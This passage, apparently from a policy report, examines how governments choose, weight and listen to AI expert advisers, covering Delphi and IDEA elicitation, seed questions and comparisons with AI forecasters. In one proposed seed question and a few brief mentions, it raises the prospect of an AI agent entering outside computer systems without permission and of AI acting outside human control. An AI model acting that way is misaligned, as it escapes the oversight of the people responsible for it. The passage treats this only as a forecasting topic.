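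Most of the panel's work depends on whether the AI Office is willing to use the panel. At a meeting in November, the office told members which of its priorities needed scientific advice. Members could propose other topics, but only for discussion with the office. They also began to plan work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. As of that meeting, the panel was still deciding what this work should cover.

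### Comparing the cases

| Advice | Legal basis | Timing | Political sponsor | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Commission appointment | Two years before the proposed law | Von der Leyen, who promised a law | Requirements for high-risk AI |
| California report, 2025 | Governor's request | Three months before the law | Newsom | Parts of SB 53 |
| Homeland Security board, 2024 | Executive order | Two months before a change of president | Biden, who left office | A voluntary framework |
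| National AI Advisory Committee, from 2022 | Act of Congress | Not tied to one decision | Biden, then none clear | Not established |
| UN advisory body, 2024 | Secretary-General's decision | Days before the compact | Guterres | Support for the present UN panel |
| International AI Safety Report, from 2024 | Commissioned by Britain | Before summits | UK government | No single decision |
| EU scientific panel, 2026 | EU law | During an investigation | The Commission | Questions to two companies |

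**Political sponsorship** has the clearest association with results. In the EU, California and the UN, the advice that had an effect was backed by a powerful sponsor who wanted action. The Homeland Security board lost its sponsor and was then disbanded. But leaders often appoint panels because they already intend to act, in which case that intention explains both the panel and the law. The evidence that losing a sponsor ends a panel's influence comes mainly from one change of administration.

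Legal standing seems to help a panel survive and get access to decision-makers. The evidence is a few months of the EU panel's work and the contrast between the two American bodies. The California report had no special legal status but probably affected legislation more than the National AI Advisory Committee did.

Governments differed in how quickly they acted on advice. California acted within three months, while the EU took two years to propose a law and five to adopt one. An official who judged the EU group's influence in 2020 would have found little, as Metzinger and Coeckelbergh did. The Homeland Security framework is the only case here in which bad timing clearly did damage.

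A **duty to reply** to advice might matter a lot, but too few of these governments had one for the cases to show whether it does. The Commission evidently felt no obligation to answer its expert group before publishing the White Paper. The duty to the EU's present panel is slightly stronger, because the AI Office must decide whether to grant its requests for companies' documents. American law formally requires more. When a committee that advises the president makes a public report, the president must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about it, or why he will do nothing. A government can satisfy such a duty with a few bland sentences, so a reply would not prove that anyone had considered the advice seriously.

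**Unanimity** weakened the advice of the EU expert group, which reached agreement partly by deleting what some members would not accept. Politicians later put versions of three deleted red lines into law. The group also reduced its warning about AI systems becoming independent of people to a footnote. Seven years later, The Indian Express reports, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address the risk of AI acting outside human control. A minister who had read only the agreed text in 2019 would have missed this concern. However, this is a single group, and people remember the objections that later looked right. Other members may have made wrong objections that have since been forgotten.

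The same problem affects the choice of cases. Panels that help to produce a law attract attention from lawyers, journalists and researchers, while a panel whose report nobody reads leaves little to study. Suppose governments appoint 100 panels, 80 of them with a powerful sponsor, and one panel in ten influences a law whether or not it has a sponsor. Eight of the ten successful panels will have sponsors. Someone who studied only those ten might conclude that sponsorship caused their success, although in this example it made no difference.

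Even the failures in the table are well known, because the Homeland Security board included some of the world's most famous executives. Many smaller panels have probably ended without a public dispute or any record of what officials did with their advice. To find out how often advice fails, researchers would need to list panels when governments appoint them and follow every one, including those that never publish anything.

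## Procedures for selecting and weighting AI advisers, and the objections to them

Researchers, officials and advisers have suggested several ways to choose AI advisers and combine their opinions more carefully. Only two have much support from studies that scored experts' answers against the truth, and most of those studies were in other fields.

| Procedure | Where AI panels or researchers use it | Evidence that it improves advice |
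|---|---|---|
| Open call with stated criteria | EU and UN panels | No direct test |
| Private estimates, discussion, revised private estimates | Several studies of AI risk | Tests against real outcomes in other fields |
| Seed questions | Forecasting research on AI | Tests against known answers in other fields |
| Separate bodies for scientific findings and for interests | Proposed for the UN, which chose a different structure | Argument only |
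| Company staff as witnesses | In part, the EU panel, which bars current staff but can request documents | Argument only |
| Short terms | EU panel (two years) | Argument only |
| Published dissent | International AI Safety Report | Argument and a few cases |
| Duty on government to reply | American committees that advise the president | Argument only |

### Scoring applications

An open call brings in more candidates, but assessors still have to compare very different people. Suppose candidate A scores 9 out of 10 for credentials and 4 on a test of judgement, while candidate B scores 5 and 8. If credentials count for 70% of the total, A wins by 7.5 to 5.9. If they count for 30%, B wins by 7.1 to 5.5. Assessors could justify choosing either candidate if they set these percentages after reading the applications, so they should publish the percentages in the call.

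A call for experts may also miss knowledgeable people who do not think of themselves as experts. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, the Great Barrier Reef study, asked each participant to nominate three experts and three people who would not usually count as experts but might have some insight. A government could add the same two requests to its application form.

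### Private estimates before and after discussion

In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, experts answer questions privately, see the group's answers without names, and then answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits them with the core principles of later methods. One of these is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", which has four steps:

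1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the first two.
2. The organisers show everyone the answers. A facilitator then leads a discussion in which experts share evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
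4. The organisers combine these answers mathematically, so nobody has to agree with the result.

Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the organisers need to put the ranges on a common scale. A simple way is to stretch or shrink each range in proportion. If an expert's best guess is 20 incidents, and the expert is 60% sure that the number will be between 10 and 30, the organisers multiply the distance from 20 to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives an 80% range of about 7 to 33.

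In the reef study, 76 people in eight groups used the protocol to predict 14 measurements, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. The groups' combined answers were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and both improved in the second round. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that the protocol also performed well on geopolitical events, compared with an equally weighted average and a prediction market. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it has also helped groups predict which research findings will replicate. Much of this evidence comes from people who helped develop the protocol, so tests by others would be valuable. In Burgman's workshops, which included some of the same researchers, discussion also improved average accuracy all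 six times.

Some researchers have applied the protocol to AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve on Cybench, a set of computer security problems. They then estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop and use malware successfully. Repeating this with harder tasks gave a curve that converts test scores into estimates of risk. In the related *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), superforecasters led the discussion between the two private rounds. This is promising because it combines the specialists' knowledge of the subject with the superforecasters' skill at questioning probabilities. But nobody has yet checked either study's estimates against real attacks.

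In the largest recent Delphi study on AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale.

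If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

The risks are not independent, because some of the categories overlap. A biological weapon made with AI's help could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. If all the risks overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the experts' average for dangerous capabilities. A minister would respond very differently to 21.5% and 85%, so the organisers of such a study should also ask experts directly for the chance of any catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Three rounds of discussion can clear up misunderstandings but cannot correct an error that all the experts share.

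Some public bodies already have rules for such exercises, which an AI panel could adapt. *Review of SEE guidelines* lists guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency and from the European Food Safety Authority, which has its own version of Delphi.

### Averaging within groups

Once members have given their final estimates, someone has to combine them. Suppose eight of a panel's ten members share a background and put the chance of a serious incident at 10%, while two members from elsewhere say 40%. The plain average is

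(8 × 10% + 2 × 40%) / 10 = 16%.

If the eight learned from the same teachers and rely on the same data, the plain average may count one opinion eight times. An official could therefore average within each group first and then average the two results:

(10% + 40%) / 2 = 25%.

However, choosing the groups requires judgement. The two outsiders may have nothing in common except that they are outsiders. The eight may include four economists and four engineers, and the two outsiders may have trained with the engineers.

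| Groups | Group averages | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 16% |
| The eight; the two | 10%, 40% | 25% |
| The eight; each outsider separately | 10%, 40%, 40% | 30% |
| Economists; engineers; the two | 10%, 10%, 40% | 20% |
| Economists; engineers with the two | 10%, 20% | 15% |

The same ten answers can give anything from 15% to 30%, depending on how they are grouped. An official who saw the answers first could choose whichever grouping supported the policy they already wanted. The official should therefore fix the groups before anyone answers, using facts such as members' employers, training and sources of data.

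Giving each group equal weight also assumes that members of the same group add nothing to one another. If errors are correlated within groups but not between them, and all members are equally accurate, each group's weight should depend on how many independent experts it is worth. With a correlation of 0.3, the group of eight is worth 8/3.1, or 2.6 independent experts, and the pair is worth 2/1.3, or 1.5. The best estimate is then

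(2.6 × 10% + 1.5 × 40%) / (2.6 + 1.5) = 21%.

It falls to 16% if the errors within groups are uncorrelated and rises to 25% if they are perfectly correlated. Nobody knows the correct figure for a new panel, so publishing both would be more honest than choosing one.

The choice won't matter if a minister would delay a model's release for any risk above 5%, because both averages exceed that limit. If the limit is 20%, the averages lead to opposite decisions, and the official should find out why the two outsiders are more worried. They may know about a failure the others haven't seen, or they may have misread the question.

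### Three seed questions about AI

A panel can test its members with seed questions whose answers will be known within months. Williams and colleagues cite advice to ask about future events rather than past ones, and to choose questions from the experts' own field rather than a neighbouring one. The following three questions would test different kinds of knowledge.

| Seed question | Form of answer | What it tests |
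|---|---|---|
| Of 100 new computer security tasks, how many will the best publicly available model complete when the government's testing institute runs them in three months? | Values with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high | Knowledge of current models and of how uncertain test results are |
| What percentage of businesses will report using AI in the national statistics office's next quarterly survey? | The same three values | Whether the expert can tell what AI can do from what firms actually do with it |
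| In the next four months, will any of five named companies confirm that one of its AI agents entered an outside computer system without permission? | A probability | Judgement about how often control fails and how openly companies report it |

The first question should have about 100 tasks because chance would affect the score too much on a smaller set. If a model can solve half of all such tasks, its score will typically vary by about five percentage points either way on a set of 100, and by 13 points on a set of 15. The organisers should also avoid tasks that current models nearly always solve or nearly always fail, because everyone would give the same answer.

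Someone who knows the technology well could do badly on the survey question by assuming that firms will adopt the technology as soon as it works. An economist who has studied how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies might do better. A member who does well on the first question and badly on the second is still useful, but mainly for advice about what models can do.

A "no" to the third question could mean that no agent broke out, or that one did and companies kept quiet about it. An expert therefore needs to judge both the technology and the companies. The organisers should define "without permission" themselves and ask two outsiders to decide the answer, so that no company can change the result by changing its definitions.

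Three questions a quarter would produce only 24 in a two-year term, which is too few to rank competent members. Ten questions a quarter would give 80, though questions about related events each provide less evidence.

A government could also ask seed questions before it appoints anyone. The UN stopped accepting applications for its panel on 31 October 2025, and the General Assembly appointed the members 104 days later. If the application form had included ten questions whose answers would be known by the end of January, the UN could have scored all 2,600 candidates without delaying the appointments.

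Using forecasting questions on an application form to select advisers has become harder because candidates can now buy AI forecasts. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the company FutureSearch produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, while one from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. Good answers may therefore not reflect the candidate's own forecasting skill.

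### Trends and AI forecasts as baselines

A government does not need a panel for forecasting if it can get forecasts at least as good more easily elsewhere. The simplest alternative is to assume that a trend will continue, which did about as well as the participants' median in the 2022 tournament. Even this method requires some judgement. Suppose AI agents can now complete tasks that take a person ten hours. In a year, that length will reach about 33 hours if it doubles every seven months, or 80 hours if it doubles every four. The UN panel's preliminary report gave a range of four to seven months, so a panel that uses this baseline should show both results.

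AI forecasting systems are a harder baseline to beat. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems in its tournaments with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team scored −20, far behind the professionals. By spring 2026 its score had risen to −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the latest round, a difference that chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals still individually did better than every AI system.

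Other comparisons show AI systems close to the best people. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, though not necessarily the world's best. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median expert had predicted AI would beat the superforecasters' score in 2030 and the median superforecaster had predicted 2028, although matching a score is easier than beating it.

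Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench answered only once, in 2024, and worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that comparisons with the 2024 answers become less reliable over time. Good Judgment also points out that one model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the organisers had shown it. The model may have done little more than copy them.

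Even people find it hard to do better than copying a market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that had clearly done better than the price it received. A government should therefore not expect each panel member to outperform a market. It can show members the market price or an AI forecast and ask them to explain any large difference from their own. If the AI forecast is 10% and the panel says 30% because it has seen confidential test results, the government has learned something it could not have got from an AI forecast costing a few dollars.

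The same approach makes it harder to cheat on seed questions. The organisers could give every candidate the AI forecast and score only the improvement on it, so someone who copied the forecast would score zero. If the AI system's Brier score is 0.15 and a candidate's is 0.12, that is a 20% improvement. But a difference of 0.03 could easily be luck unless the candidate had answered well over 100 questions.

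These comparisons mostly use questions that resolve within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists several kinds of question on which AI systems' accuracy is unproven, including conditional questions about what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

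Even an accurate forecast of what will happen if a policy is adopted may not show what the policy would cause. For example, governments may be more likely to pass strict AI laws after a serious incident. A forecaster could then correctly predict more incidents in countries with strict laws, even if the laws reduce the danger. An adviser who can explain what would have happened without the law is more useful to a minister than a forecaster who gives only the probability.

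AI systems also seem to share human forecasters' difficulty in predicting AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. Telling an AI system to assume fast progress does not help much, because the system merely raises all its estimates without working out the consequences. Specialists therefore have a better chance of improving on an AI forecast about AI progress than on one about elections or prices.

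The Metaculus tournaments are also evidence that selection by track record can work. In the summer round, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26. In the spring round, Metaculus chose the best ten on about 200 questions and compared them with the professionals on 99 others, so good results on one set carried over to another. But the AI systems in an open tournament probably differ in skill much more than the members of an expert panel, and no one choosing a panel will have 200 scored questions by which to judge the candidates.

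Some organisations already publish or buy AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch publishes forecasts from three AI systems beside those of its political scientists. The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

### Keeping findings apart from interests

Better estimates will not help if companies or governments can rewrite the findings. In April 2025, while countries were negotiating the UN panel, a proposal written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, suggested dividing the panel's work between separate bodies (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it.

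People who currently work for a government or company, or receive significant payment from one, could not sit on the expert committee, but former employees could. This is stricter than the EU panel's rule, which covers only ties to AI providers. It would also exclude the government chief scientific advisers whom several countries nominated to the International AI Safety Report.

The committee would hear from companies through an industry council that met at least three times a year. Morse and colleagues think company staff may share more of what they know if the meetings are regular. A second council would represent civil society. Both councils would comment on drafts of the report, so companies could press for softer findings before publication, though civil society groups could press for stronger ones. Each of the four working groups of 15 to 20 experts could also include up to three people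 with ties to industry, or 15–20% of the seats.

A government that wanted a clearer separation could treat company staff purely as witnesses. The panel would question them, publish as much of their evidence as confidentiality allowed, and write its findings after they had left. This would give the panel facts about unreleased models without giving companies a say in the conclusions, but a witness need not mention a problem that nobody asks about, whereas a fellow panel member might. To compare the arrangements, a government could give the same question to two groups, one with company members and one with company witnesses, and score their forecasts a year later.

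The proposed council of states could add footnotes recording its members' disagreement, or change the report's text with a two-thirds majority (27 of the 40 states). Morse and colleagues accept this because governments are more likely to use a report they have approved, and a vote is faster than the consensus that the IPCC requires. However, 27 governments could delete a finding on which every expert agreed. Publishing the experts' version beside the approved one would let readers see what the governments had changed. The UN instead created a single panel of 40 individuals and allowed company employees to join, so the Oxford structure remains untested.

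The proposal recommends that reports include "all credible positions" when experts disagree. Someone still has to decide what is credible, and a majority could leave out a warning by calling it unrealistic. Publishing every member's estimate without names would avoid this. In the example of the ten members, readers would see eight estimates of 10% and two of 40%, whatever the drafters thought of the higher ones.

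Morse and colleagues propose renewable two-year terms, like the EU's. Short terms let a government replace people whose knowledge of AI is out of date, but they leave less time to build track records. Replacing half the members each year would at least ensure that some always had a year's experience. The proposal would also have organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute help run the working groups, because experts with full-time jobs elsewhere may leave early and take their experience with them.

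Requiring governments to reply to advice could make it clearer what they do with it. For the replies to be useful, governments would need to say which recommendations they accepted, why they rejected the others, and what evidence would change their minds.

### Short-run scores and long-run risk

Critics of scoring can point out that it tests experts on the wrong questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that people's accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no relation to their estimates of long-run risk.

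This is a good reason not to use seed questions to weight estimates about 2100. But many government decisions depend on the next year or two, for example on how soon a model could help an amateur attack a power grid. Scores on questions about the coming months are more relevant to those decisions. For risks later in the century, a panel could give its members equal weight and publish the full range of their estimates.

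Questions that resolve within a few years would not help much either. In the 2023 debate between people who were worried about AI and people who were not, one of the best such questions could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. A minister probably cannot use any scoring method to find out soon which side is right.

### Experts who play to the test or refuse to take it

An expert who knows that scores matter may spend more time on seed questions than on the panel's real work, or buy the answers. A government could reduce both problems by keeping the questions secret until the test and by scoring candidates against an AI forecast. But if only the top scorer wins a seat, candidates may do better by giving extreme answers and hoping they turn out to be right. A government should therefore set a pass mark instead of appointing the highest scorers.

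Some experts may refuse to take a test. The organisers of the reef study personally invited 305 people, and 76 took part. Eminent researchers may be especially reluctant, because a bad score would damage their reputations and a good one would hardly improve them. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that the design of such an exercise affects how willing experts are to engage with it.

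Anonymity seems to help. Participants in the reef study used code names, and Saeri and colleagues published only combined results. Saeri's co-authors, many of whom took part as experts, include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës of the EU panel and Aleksandra Korolova of the UN panel. So some members of official panels have been willing to join a study that involves giving numerical answers. They might be less willing if a ministry used their individual scores to decide whether to reappoint them. A government could begin by giving each member their own score privately and publishing only the panel's score.

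### Weights and democratic legitimacy

Numerical weights may also be politically unacceptable. Suppose the UN panel used test scores to weight its 40 members, and most of the weight went to five people from two rich countries. The other governments would have little reason to accept the findings, even if the method was sound. A member with a weight of zero would have little reason to keep working.

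Even on panels without numerical weights, the people who write the first draft and the chair who approves the final one usually have more influence than the other members, and nobody votes on how much. Numerical weights would at least make these differences visible, and governments could agree on the weighting rule before anyone knew who would benefit.

Test scores may be a reason to trust one member's estimate of how likely an incident is, but they are no reason to prefer that member's view of how much risk a country should accept. If a panel weights only its estimates of fact, elected ministers still decide what to do about them. The panel could also publish the equally weighted result beside the weighted one. Nobody would need to settle which is more legitimate unless they led to different decisions. In that case, a minister would find equal weights much easier to defend than weights that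 ten or 20 test questions can change completely.

Using a test to select members raises fewer difficulties than using it to weight them. Governments already choose many civil servants by examination, and every member who passed would have the same standing on the panel.

### Balance and accuracy

Quotas for countries or disciplines can force a panel to pass over more accurate candidates, but a varied panel can be more accurate even if its members are individually less so. If the errors of ten members from similar backgrounds each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.55. If the errors of ten members from varied backgrounds had a correlation of only 0.2, the variance of their average would be 0.28 times that of a single member. The varied panel would therefore be more accurate unless its members' individual error variance was nearly twice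 that of the similar panel's members.

This argument works only if the quota lowers the correlation, which a nationality quota may not do. A panel that kept its members' private answers to seed questions could eventually measure which differences in background matter. Until then, the accuracy argument for national quotas is a guess, although governments may still want them for fairness and trust.

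Balancing a panel by opinion creates a different problem, because the average then depends on whom the official invited. The 2023 debate had equal numbers of worried participants and sceptics, and averaging the two sides' medians gives about 10%. If nine in ten participants had been sceptics, the same calculation would have given about 2%, even with no change in anyone's opinion. A panel that includes both sides to hear their arguments should therefore report their estimates separately.
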